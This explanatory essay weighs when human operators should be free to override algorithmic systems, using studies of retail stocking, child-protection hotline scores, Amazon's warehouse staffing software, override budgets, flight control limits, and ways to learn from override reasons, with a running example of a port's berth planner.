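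In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, the accounting researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole describe their study of which parts a retailer should stock in each shop. Managers overrode the software in about 48% of decisions, and 38% of all decisions were overrides they probably shouldn't have made. This implies that only roughly one in five overrides was right. By the break-even rule, a right override would have to gain almost four times as much as a wrong one lost. The managers did better than this with new products and products with volatile demand.

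That last result seems to conflict with Revilla and colleagues' finding that people add least when uncertainty is high and the forecast is short-range. The two studies looked at different decisions, so both may be right. A manager can help with volatile demand only if she knows what is causing the volatility, such as a garage closing next to the shop.

### Child-protection hotlines

Some of the best evidence for overrides comes from a software fault. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child-protection hotline a tool that scored the risk to children in each case from 1 to 20. Staff used the score, the call itself and the county's records to decide whether to send an investigator. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the cases that the tool flagged as most serious. The county later discovered that the tool had been misreading some of its data,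 often by wrongly recording a zero, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. Staff seem to have been right to do so, because more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

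Staff paid some attention to the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved its most serious flag, up from 58% of similar cases before. They were less good at noticing when a score was too high, except near the top of the scale. They investigated 57% of the cases the tool had flagged as most serious by mistake, compared with 66% of all the cases it flagged that way.

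De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that staff could still open the records the tool had misread. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. Someone hired later, who had always started from the score, might have caught fewer mistakes.

It is less clear whether the staff made better decisions than the tool would have made alone. An earlier analysis found the tool alone 4.5% more accurate than staff using it. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) found it 2% less accurate, after changes to the data and its preparation. In both analyses, the staff's decisions showed less racial disparity than the tool's would have.

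Two randomised trials have since tested similar tools elsewhere. In *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), teams of social workers dealt with 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect and could see risk scores for a random selection of the families, which they were free to ignore. Children in families whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found that showing supervisors a score in 4,752 cases in Northampton County reduced later reports of maltreatment.

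These trials show that a score can help people who remain free to disagree with it, but not directly that this freedom helped, because neither trial had a group in which the tool made the decisions. Grimon and Mills say such a group would have been legally and practically impossible. They instead estimated what the tool would have done alone and concluded that the social workers using it probably did better.

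They suggest that this was partly because the score measured something narrower than the social workers cared about. It predicted whether a child would end up in foster care within two years. The social workers also had to consider whether an investigation would help, which depends on things like a recent change in the family and isn't guaranteed even when the risk is high. In the bail study, by contrast, the algorithm predicted the only outcomes that judges were allowed to consider, so a good judge had much less to add.

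### Taking over from an AI agent

In the cases so far, a person changes one recommendation, but someone supervising an AI agent may have to take over halfway through a task. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which Alibaba tested this on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised an AI agent that handled some routine chats, while also dealing with other customers themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent.

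A monitoring algorithm passed a chat to the supervising worker if the problem was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own. The researchers matched each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

| What happened in the chat | Number of chats | Length | Customers who came back about the same problem | Rating out of 5 |
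|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm passed on a technical problem | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm passed on a frustrated customer | 954 | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 3,874 | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

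Workers did quite well when they took over a chat after a technical failure. The customer lost some time but was about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat. Workers did much worse with customers who were already frustrated, replying more slowly, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as lost causes. The algorithm also tended to hand over frustrated customers late in the chat, whereas workers who stepped in on their own usually did so earlier.

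It is hard to say how much of this was the workers' fault, because the algorithm picked out these 954 customers for being unhappy. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, but the customers in the matched chats may have been calm. The comparison also doesn't show whether taking over was better than letting the agent continue, because it only compares the chats that workers took over with chats that a person handled throughout.

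The agent also dates from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable, so they would probably need human help less often. The problem of people intervening too late is likely to last longer. At the port, the planner's job is easier if the software asks for help when it finds conflicting records for Berth 2 than if it waits until the captain is complaining over the radio.

### When overrides help

In these results, overrides tend to improve decisions when the person has relevant information that the system lacks, and to make them worse when the override comes from habit, noise or pressure.

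The hotline staff could see records that the tool had misread, and the best judges paid attention to relevant facts that the algorithm did not use. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* gives the examples of supplier strikes and competitors' shortages, which a planner may know about but a forecasting system may not take into account. The broken fenders at Berth 2 are an even better example, because the planner can check them and they settle the matter. A general feeling that the software is too optimistic about late ships is a much weaker reason to override it, since its data probably cover more late ships than she has seen.

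Habit explains many of the small changes to forecasts. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that managers in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then get tired and let the later ones through. There is no reason to expect the earlier forecasts to be worse.

Noise is anything that affects a decision without reliably predicting the outcome. The judges who became stricter after an unrelated violent case were responding to noise, as were planners who invented a reason for every bump in a sales graph. Such people may sincerely believe they have private information, so an operator's stated reason for an override does not by itself show whether the override was a good one.

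Pressure from independent shop owners affected how managers at a car-parts retailer overrode its stocking software. These owners were careful with their cash and suspected that the software was a ploy to sell them more stock. When managers overrode it, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for company-owned shops and 37% of the time for independent ones, and their decisions for the independent shops were worse as a result. A berth planner could similarly give a shipping line a better berth because its agent keeps ringing her.

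The pattern has exceptions. Zalando's managers may sometimes have helped because they could exceed a limit on the algorithm. The retailer's planners who raised forecasts to avoid empty shelves had a different goal from the software's. An organisation that finds many overrides like these should consider whether it has given the software the wrong limit or goal.

A port should also be careful about applying these averages to its own staff. Most of the decisions in these studies were about people or products. Port staff can often resolve a doubt by radioing the quay, whereas a judge has no equivalent way to check whether a defendant will come back to court.

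### Rare disasters

All these studies measure ordinary decisions, but a main reason to let people override a system is to prevent the occasional disaster. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and, in another case, thousands of products for a penny each. The penny prices cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who looked at either price would have noticed the mistake.

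The value of a person who can override the software can easily be missed in an average. Suppose a port's software makes an error that would cost $10 million once in every 100,000 decisions, and planners who are free to override it would catch half of these errors. That freedom is worth $50 per decision ($10 million × 0.5 / 100,000). If the planners' needless changes cost an average of $20 per decision, the port is still $30 per decision better off letting them intervene.

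Suppose the port runs a trial with 37,855 decisions, as many as in the bail study. The chance that the trial includes none of these errors is (1 − 1/100,000)^37,855, or about 68%. The port would therefore probably see only the $20 cost, and might take away the planners' power to override for what looked like a very good reason. But even if a trial of that size included no such errors, a standard statistical rule of thumb implies that their true rate could still be as high as 3 / 37,855, or about one in 12,600.

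Researchers also avoid conditions where disasters are likely. Zalando chose its first set of products to limit business risk, and its algorithm could still move prices only within set limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately showing hotline staff wrong scores would be unethical, so they had to rely on a fault that was usually mild. The studies therefore provide very little evidence of what people do when a system goes badly wrong.

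This uncertainty does not automatically favour overrides, because people can cause disasters too. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that the automatic system had correctly started, and a trial of ordinary shifts would almost certainly have missed that danger as well. The break-even rule still applies to such cases, but g and l are enormous and nobody has a good estimate of q. A port can use a simulator to measure how often its planners spot a serious error and how often they make a safe plan dangerous. It would still have to estimate from accident and near-miss records how often either situation comes up on a real night shift.

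## How much freedom to override should front-line operators have?

A port must decide what its planners may change on an ordinary night, even if it has no good estimate of how they behave in a disaster. The term "operator control" doesn't settle this, because it covers both the port company's freedom to make decisions without the system's builder and the freedom the company gives its own staff. Abu-Ghazaleh's view that the customer should draw the autonomy boundary concerns only the company's freedom.

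### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon both builds and operates the software it is testing to assign warehouse workers to jobs, so no outside vendor can take control away from the company, but its warehouse managers could still lose theirs. In July 2026 Business Insider reported on internal documents and messages that described managers resisting the software. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, one tool, DOPLERS, calculates how many people to assign, and another, Full Facility Load Balancing, recommends moving people between areas. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) adds that the second tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes. Amazon's documents projected savings of $193 million a year, a figure the company now calls inaccurate and hypothetical.

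At first, Amazon's tools only made recommendations, and some managers kept more people in their own areas than the software advised. Amazon also complained in its documents that managers had edited time records to hide extra hours. The company concluded that good recommendations were not enough without controls to enforce them. It began to track manual changes more closely and planned to limit how far managers could depart from the software. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a planning document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked the product team to switch it off at once and promised to explain later, and the team paused it within minutes.

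The managers objected mainly that the software lacked information they had on the warehouse floor. It recommended cutting staff after brief dips in the number of packages, although the work could pick up again minutes later, according to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*. Managers also said that it pulled people away from urgent areas, stopped them from reassigning idle workers, and caused packages to circle the building instead of going through the first time. One asked whether the software understood that a large man called Henry was much better at "chasing" than a small 67-year-old called Henrietta. The manager may have known something the software didn't, but a company that assigns jobs by age and size risks discriminating. A record of how quickly each person does the job would be a fairer guide.

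Amazon said the report's premise was wrong. Its spokesperson said that the company was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the tools only gave them better information. According to Amazon, the quotations did not describe the current system but came from an early planning document and a channel where a few managers gave feedback on the pilot. This reply is compatible with the documents, because managers could have had the final say in July while Amazon planned to restrict it by December.

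Amazon's documents also argue that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly right, because if managers keep changing the staffing, the results reflect their changes as well as the software's recommendations. But Amazon could measure accuracy by enforcing the recommendations only on randomly chosen shifts, much as Zalando blocked price cuts on randomly chosen products. One of Amazon's measures of success for 2026 was a fall in the number of manual changes. This would be a poor test of the software, because the number would also fall if managers lost the power to make changes.

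Shopifreaks points out that it is hard to make managers trust software while holding them accountable for its decisions. If Amazon enforces the recommendations and a manager therefore cannot send anyone to a blocked conveyor, that manager should not have to answer for the backlog.

### Two changes per machine

A company can also let its staff override the software but limit how often. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and 4,000 products. Software set the quantity of each product in each machine. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. One group could not override the software, another could override it freely, and the third could make at most two downward overrides (cuts to the software's quantities) per machine.

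Free overrides reduced inventory by 1.95%, but they also reduced sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides reduced inventory by 1.28%, about two-thirds as much, without harming sales.

Lost sales can cost far more than a retailer saves by holding less stock. Suppose a retailer holds $10 million of stock, sells $100 million of goods a year and makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. Letting operators override freely would cut its stock by $195,000. If holding stock costs 25% of its value a year, that would save about $49,000, but the lost sales would cost $238,000 in profit. Limited overrides would save $32,000 without reducing sales.

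A limit on overrides can help by reducing their number, which is useful if they do harm on average, and by making workers choose among them. Suppose a worker is considering five cuts at one machine, which would change profit by $6, $3, −$2, −$4 and −$5. If she makes all five, the company loses $2. If she may make only two and picks them at random, it loses 80 cents on average. If she can tell which two are best, it gains $9.

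Zhao and colleagues found that workers under the limit chose better products to override. They tested this by estimating a "local average treatment effect", which here means the effect on the products that workers changed because they had permission to. Comparing whole groups would not be enough, because workers may have left most products in a group unchanged. For example, if all products had equal sales and workers with free overrides had changed 10% of them, a 1.19% fall in total sales would mean an average fall of 11.9% on the products they changed.

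The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products that carried high incentives and for products whose sales were still growing. Experience probably helps because a limit is only useful to someone who can tell which of her doubts are strongest. The result for growing products matches the car-parts trial, in which managers beat the software on the same kind of product.

The limit would do harm when a machine needs more than two cuts. If a school closes for a week, the quantities of almost every product in its vending machine should be reduced, but a worker who may change only two products has to load the rest. The retailer could allow an exception for closures, but only if it had anticipated them when it set the rule. Zalando's first trial instead filtered overrides by using the company's forecasts to identify the price cuts that looked worst. A limit on the number of overrides leaves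 the choice to the worker, so it can allow a good override that a filter based on the company's data would have rejected.

### When to spend an override

A worker with two overrides per machine can look at every product before choosing where to use them, but a planner with two overrides per week has to decide on Monday whether to use one without knowing what will come up later in the week. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models the planner's problem, using the example of a caseworker who places homeless households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing and can depart from the recommended placement only a limited number of times.

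In the model, the caseworker sees how much good an override would do today and then uses it or saves it. The best rule is to override only if today's gain is at least the value of keeping the override. Let W(n, k) be the average total gain from having k overrides with n days left and using them as well as possible. The threshold with n days left is then

W(n − 1, k) − W(n − 1, k − 1)

which is how much worse off the caseworker will be from tomorrow with one override fewer.

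The simplest case has two days and one override. Suppose the gain on each day is 0 with a chance of 1/2, 2 with a chance of 1/4, and 10 with a chance of 1/4. On the last day there is no reason to save the override, so its value is the average gain:

1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 10 = 3

The threshold on the first day is therefore 3, so the caseworker should pass up a gain of 2 and take a gain of 10. This rule gives an average total gain of 4.75, because there is a 1/4 chance of taking 10 at once and a 3/4 chance of keeping an override worth 3. Using the override at the first chance to do any good would give an average of 4.5.

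The threshold depends on how many days and overrides are left. With three days and one override, it rises to 4.75. Two overrides over the last two days are worth 6 and one is worth 4.75, so with three days and two overrides the threshold falls to the difference, 1.25, and a gain of 2 is worth taking.

Multiplying every gain by 1,000 also multiplies the threshold by 1,000, so the caseworker's choices stay the same. The choices depend on how the gains are spread. If the gain were equally likely to be 0 or 6, the average would still be 3, but the caseworker would use the override on the first day half the time instead of a quarter. In general, rare but very large gains favour waiting, while gains of similar size favour using overrides early.

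Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. The odds that caseworkers departed from the usual placement were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Caseworkers were also less likely to hold back transitional housing after other households had moved out of it. Both patterns fit people who are rationing their overrides. But these caseworkers had no fixed budget and no algorithm to override, so the researchers inferred the "usual" placement from the caseworkers' past decisions. The researchers also accept that Mondays may bring a different mix of cases after the weekend.

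The model shows how to use a limited supply of overrides, but it can't justify the limit. Its caseworker always knows the true gain and never makes a harmful override, so allowing more overrides never makes the result worse. In the example, having an override available on both days would raise the average gain from 4.75 to 6. The vending workers did better under a limit because they sometimes made bad overrides, and the model doesn't include such mistakes.

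### Why a fixed budget is dangerous

When a vending worker runs out of overrides, a machine gets too many crisps, but the consequences can be more serious at a port. If our berth planner had two overrides per night and had used both by 3 a.m., she would have to send the late ship to the berth with the broken fenders. Even with one left, following the model could mean accepting a plan that she knows will cause minor damage, to save the override in case something worse comes up before morning.

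A planner can run out of overrides even when her budget is larger than the average number she needs. Suppose the software makes 20 berth decisions a night and each has a 5% chance of needing an override. She will need one override a night on average. With a budget of two, she will still run short on about one night in 13 if the errors are independent, because she will need three or more.

Software errors are often correlated, although the model assumes that the gains from overriding are independent. A bad update or a faulty tide gauge can spoil every plan on the same night, and the planner then runs out of overrides just when the software is least reliable. Pokharel and colleagues say that settings where a rare override can prevent a disaster, such as intensive care triage, still need investigation.

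A port could limit changes that planners make for convenience or punctuality and leave safety overrides unlimited. Some planners would then say every change was for safety. The port should let those changes take effect and review the reasons the next day, much as US law allows a pilot to break a flight rule in an emergency, subject to later review. The port will have to accept some false safety claims, but these do less harm than a planner who hesitates over a real safety problem.

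### Limits that pilots can push through

An organisation can also limit how far an override may go, as Airbus and Boeing have done in different ways. In the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, computers interpret the movements of the pilot's sidestick and, in normal operation, enforce hard limits. They will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees however far the pilot pushes the stick, and they will not let the pilot stall it or, with the flaps in, subject it to more than 2.5 times the force of gravity. The Boeing 777 also has computers that interpret the pilot's inputs, but its limits are soft. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank the control wheel resists, but a pilot who applies more force can keep rolling.

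A hard limit has an advantage in an emergency. If a mountain appears ahead, an A320 pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will hold the aircraft just short of a stall. A 777 pilot has to judge how far to pull, with the help of warnings and a control column that gets harder to pull.

A 777 pilot can exceed the 2.5 g design limit if necessary, but the A320's computers prevent its pilot from doing so. Regulators require an airliner's structure to survive one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, so an aircraft designed for 2.5 g should hold together, at least briefly, at 3.75 g.

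Billings's objection to hard limits therefore depends on where the limits are set. The crew that banked to 50 degrees to avoid a collision could have done the same in an A320, which allows up to 67 degrees. But the pilots who saved their aircraft by exceeding the legal limits on force might not have been able to do that in an A320.

A hard limit also depends on good data. In October 2008, false readings from one unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 led the flight computers to react as if the aircraft were close to a stall. They pushed the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The first time, the captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft initially did not seem to respond. On Air France 447, by contrast, the computers detected that the airspeed data were bad and withdrew the stall protection, which left the pilots without a limit they were used to.

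Airbus uses some limits that pilots can override and others that they can't. If an A320 pilot banks beyond 33 degrees and lets go of the stick, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees. Holding a steeper bank takes continuous, deliberate effort, and the computers prevent the pilot from exceeding 67 degrees.

A port could copy this arrangement by having its software prompt the planner to confirm a change that adds two hours of delay, but block any attempt to put a ship that sits 14 metres deep at a berth with 12 metres of water. Somebody on the night shift must be able to correct the recorded depth if it is wrong. The port should also keep confirmations rare, since planners who see one for every change will click through them all.

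Airline flights rarely come near 67 degrees of bank, so the A320's hard limits leave pilots free to make almost every decision they normally face. By contrast, hard enforcement of a staffing plan could affect a warehouse manager every three minutes. Airbus's experience is therefore weak support for what Amazon's documents proposed.

### Widening authority in stages

An organisation can change the boundary over time. Suppose a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. Beyond 500 patients, they check a weekly sample.

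The AI thus moves from acting after approval to acting alone. Longer stages give stronger evidence of safety. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of thumb for rare events implies that the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100. After 500 cases without one, it could be as high as 3 in 500, or 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be alarming for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The short list of treatments probably protects patients more than the first 100 approvals do.

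Checking a weekly sample is a slow way to find rare errors. If one prescription in 200 is wrong and a physician checks 20 a week, the physician has about a 10% chance of seeing an error in any given week (1 − (199/200)^20). Sampling is better suited to detecting when a system has become much worse.

A port that copied this scheme should also set a required result for each stage, because 100 approvals mean little if the planner spent two seconds on each. It also needs a way to return decisions to an earlier stage, and should do this for the affected decisions after a major software update, because one version's record is weaker evidence about the next.

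Organisations can widen their staff's authority in the same way. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, giving different workers different limits raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%. Nobody has yet tested this policy on real workers. It also requires the company to know who is good at overriding, and the bail study could not reliably identify which judges were. Giving wider authority to everyone who has finished a training course would be cruder, but planners could see how to earn it.

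### What the port can undo

The acne scheme starts with a mild treatment for a condition that is rarely urgent. Each kind of decision can likewise have its own boundary, based on how easily someone can undo the decision and how much harm it can do. At the imaginary port, the boundaries might be as follows.

| Decision | Can the port undo it? | Likely cost of a mistake | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
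| Send a trailer to a different stack | Yes, within minutes | A wasted trip | Software acts alone |
| Change a crew's start time | Yes, until the crew sets out | Overtime and annoyance | Software acts unless the planner vetoes it |
| Give a late ship a new berth | With difficulty once it has berthed | A damaged hull or an injury | Planner approves first |
| Stop a crane when someone walks under it | Yes | A short delay | Software or anyone on the quay acts at once |

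Whether a decision should need the planner's approval depends on how much an error would cost as well as how often errors occur. The value of an approval is roughly the chance of an error, times the loss it would cause, times the share of errors the planner would catch. Suppose one berth decision in 2,000 would cause a $100,000 loss and the planner catches half of these errors. Approval is then worth $25 per decision, which easily justifies a $5 check. If one trailer order in 100 wastes a $20 trip and the planner again catches half, approval is worth only 10 cents per order. Asking her to approve trailer orders would therefore waste her time, even though the software makes mistakes with them 20 times as often.

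Approving trailer orders could also make her worse at checking berths. If approving a thousand a night left her so tired that she caught only one berth error in 20, her approval of a berth would be worth $2.50, less than the check costs. Leaving trailer orders to the software is therefore partly a way to save her attention for ships.

The combined effect of many small decisions may be irreversible even if each decision can be reversed. Software that rechecks staffing every three minutes does so 200 times in a ten-hour shift. A manager can send a worker back after any single move, but can't recover the hours the worker spent walking between areas. A company that lets software make small changes without approval should therefore limit how many changes it makes to one person's work in a day.

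Speed can outweigh both considerations, which is why protective relays disconnect a faulty power line without anyone's approval, even though this may black out a town.

Stopping is usually less dangerous than starting, so a port can let either the planner or the software halt a crane and require both to agree before it moves again. This rule fails when halting is itself dangerous. A ship halfway into its berth in a strong wind will drift if the tugs stop pushing, so the pilot and the tug crews have to agree before they begin on which manoeuvre "stop" means.

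## How can builders turn the reasons for overrides into changes to the system?

Planners will keep overriding some plans wherever a port draws these boundaries. If the software sends large ships to Berth 2 every week and the planner moves them every week, the builder could change the software so that she no longer has to. The builder first has to find out why she moves them, because identical overrides can call for different changes.

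### Four hours or two

Suppose the software recommends a plan with 4 hours of delay and 2 crane moves (shifts of a crane from one berth to another). The planner replaces it with a plan that has 2 hours of delay and 5 crane moves, accepting 3 extra moves to save 2 hours.

If this was a preference, it puts a limit on how much an hour's delay matters to her. Let w be the number of crane moves that an hour of delay is worth. The software gives each plan a cost of w × delay + moves and picks the plan with the lowest cost. The planner's plan is at least as good as the software's if

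2w + 5 ≤ 4w + 2

which means that w ≥ 1.5. An hour's delay is therefore worth at least 1.5 moves to her. If the software has been using w = 1, it gives its own plan a cost of 6 and hers a cost of 7, so the builder should raise the weight. At exactly 1.5 both plans cost 8, so the new weight has to be slightly higher before the software prefers hers.

Now suppose she changed the plan because the 2-move plan relied on a crane that had broken down. That plan was impossible, so she never chose between the two, and the builder can't learn anything about w from her decision. The builder should leave the weights unchanged and give the software the crane's status. If the builder raised w anyway, crews would move cranes more often on ordinary nights to avoid delays that may not justify the extra moves, and the software would still assign work to broken cranes.

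### Working backwards from decisions

The general method for estimating a weight like w is inverse optimisation. As Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) explain in their review *Inverse Optimization*, it starts with decisions and looks for the goal or limits that would make them the best ones, or nearly so. This is the reverse of ordinary optimisation, which looks for the best decision given a goal and some limits. *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (2018) suggests using it to transfer an experienced planner's knowledge into decision-support software, since planners often refine their goals over many years without writing them down.

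One override gives only a lower limit on w. Suppose on another night the planner considers a plan with 2 hours of delay and 4 moves, but keeps one with 3 hours and 1 move. Then 3w + 1 ≤ 2w + 4, so w is at most 3, and any value from 1.5 to 3 fits both nights. Classical versions of the method often pick the fitting value closest to the existing estimate, which here would raise the weight from 1 to 1.5. This rule is cautious because it changes the software no more than the decisions require.

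Real planners are less consistent. On a third night, she might choose 5 hours and 1 move over 4 hours and 2 moves, which implies that w is at most 1. No value fits all three nights, so newer versions of the method find the value with the smallest total misfit. Misfit can be measured as how much worse her choice looks than the alternative. At w = 1.5, her third choice counts as 8.5 crane moves and the alternative as 8. Her other choices fit, so the total misfit is half a crane move, which is the smallest any value gives.

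That compromise makes sense if the third choice was a slip. But if she let the ship wait because a tug was late, the builder should leave that night out of the calculation. Chan and colleagues list inconsistent behaviour, noisy measurements and unobserved circumstances as reasons a model may not fit every decision. The misfit looks much the same in each case, so somebody has to ask the planner what happened.

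*Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) addresses how inverse optimisation can estimate limits as well as weights. But if a planner never sends large ships to Berth 2, her past choices don't show whether she thinks the water is too shallow or just dislikes the berth. A builder who mistakes dislike for a depth limit will forbid a berth that the port could use in an emergency, while the opposite mistake will let the software run a ship aground if the saving is large enough.

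A builder can also use a range of weights instead of a single one. The method in *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (2024) learns a range of plausible values from past decisions, then recommends a plan that works well across it. In the first example, the planner's plan costs 8 at w = 1.5 and 11 at w = 3, while the software's original plan costs 8 and 14. Her plan never costs more within that range, so the software can recommend it without an exact value for an hour's delay.

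### Recording the override and asking why

The builder and the port record each override, ask for the reason, categorize and check it, choose a change to the system, test the change on past cases, release it and tell the planner.

Besides the two plans and the planner's reason, the record should include the software's data and version at the time. Without the original data, a builder investigating the override on Monday may find the crane correctly listed as broken, because somebody updated its status on Sunday. The record should also include changes that planners make before the software runs, such as closing a berth, since these can reveal missing information too.

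Giving a reason for an override has to take the planner very little time. If she makes four overrides a night, she loses less than a minute when each explanation takes ten seconds, but 20 minutes when each requires a five-minute form. With the longer form, she will probably start accepting plans she would otherwise have changed.

Tesla's driver-assistance software shows how asking operators for their reasons can go wrong. Electrek reports that when drivers took over, a request for feedback used to disappear after a few seconds if they ignored it. After an update, it stayed on the screen until they chose "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or recorded a voice note. Tesla had replaced an earlier option, "Other", with "Navigation" after drivers complained that they had no good way to report route problems. According to ArenaEV, the options still don't always match what happened,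 so drivers often pick one at random. The request also appears immediately after a takeover, when the driver should be watching the road.

A port could ask the planner why she overrode the system once the new orders have gone out and she has a quiet moment. It could offer a few reasons that fit her decision, and let her type or speak her own answer or skip the question. A missing answer is better than a random one because the builder can see that it is missing.

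### What doctors click

Hospital prescribing software often asks doctors for a reason when they dismiss a warning. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers 3.1 million warnings about drug interactions from ten US sites. Prescribers overrode 91% of them. The sites' menus contained 177 reasons in total, and one site offered 100. Half of the 177, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", had nothing to do with drug interactions, typically because a site used one list for every kind of warning. Prescribers still chose these irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times.

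The menus can also be too vague to help. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. For 43%, the recorded reason was "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. For another 38%, the record showed that the doctor had selected no reason. Doctors typed their own explanation 13,461 times, but 68% of these entries were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

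Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 of these overrides and judged 79% appropriate, but the hospitals had mostly lost the chance to learn from them. Some of the bad overrides also deserved attention, since the pharmacists approved only 16 of the 37 overrides of warnings about newly recorded allergies.

Doctors give some override reasons to avoid blame. Wright and colleagues point out that a recorded reason may help a prescriber who later faces a malpractice allegation. "Will monitor" and "benefit outweighs risk" sound responsible whether or not the doctor has thought about the patient. With other reasons, such as "defer to pharmacist", the doctor passes the decision on, but the software does not necessarily notify the pharmacist.

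A berth planner has the same incentive, so she might choose "safety" as the reason for every override. That protects her, but the builder can't use it to improve the system. Recording a fact, such as that a crane was listed as out of service, protects her just as well, and the builder can check it.

Software can also help operators do what they promise when they override a warning. Wright and colleagues recommend letting a doctor who intends to monitor a patient order the necessary test from the warning itself. Most doctors now have to order it separately and may forget.

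### Angry comments

Free text is more useful when people think they have something to say. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student researcher happened to notice that some override comments were furious. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) investigated whether such comments could reveal broken warnings. Until then, the comments had been stored in a database and nobody had acted on them.

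Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 warning rules fired at least once, and 120 of them had at least ten comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. The reviewer found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 could be improved. Together, these were more than a quarter of all the rules in use. A rule counted as broken if even one warning contradicted its logic.

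One rule warned doctors about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a spoiled blood sample) instead of a number. After the hospital group fixed the rule, warnings fell from 977 a week to 474. Another rule, which drew the comment "you are stupid" from one doctor, told doctors to prescribe a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database put carvedilol in a different class.

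Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to decide which rules to investigate first. When they ranked rules by how often doctors commented, only 8 of the top 20 had problems, compared with about 12 expected in a random 20. When they ranked rules by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had problems. A trained text classifier found 17, but it took much more work to set up. The hospital group chose to read every comment, and its software team now gets them in a daily email with the cranky ones highlighted.

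Reading every comment gets harder as the number grows. Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 comments in a year, or about 235 a day. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight warnings. Five experts then rated its summaries and those of two physicians without knowing who had written which. On a five-point scale, they gave GPT-4's summaries 3.4 for completeness and the physicians' 2.7, and rated the two about equally for usefulness. Today's models are much more capable. But a summary of common reasons can leave out the one unusual comment that reveals a fault, so the builder should keep the original comments available.

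Builders can't learn about missing warnings from override comments, because nobody can override a warning that never appeared. Likewise, a planner at the port won't complain that the software never considered a good plan.

### Matching the remedy to the reason

A useful question when sorting reasons is what would have had to be different for the software to recommend the planner's choice itself.

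| Reason for the override | Example at the port | Likely remedy | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Nobody recorded the broken fenders | A new input, such as a berth-condition field | Who knew, and when |
| Physical limit | The berth is too shallow at low tide | A constraint | The measured depth |
| Different priority | An hour's delay matters more than the software assumes | New weights | Whether the port's managers agree |
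| Fault | The software uses a berth marked as closed | A repair | Whether the builder can reproduce it |
| Wrong person or moment | The planner gets a warning meant for the yard manager | Send it to someone else, or later | Who can act on it |
| Habit | The planner changes the first plan of every shift | Training, or nothing | Whether the changes help |

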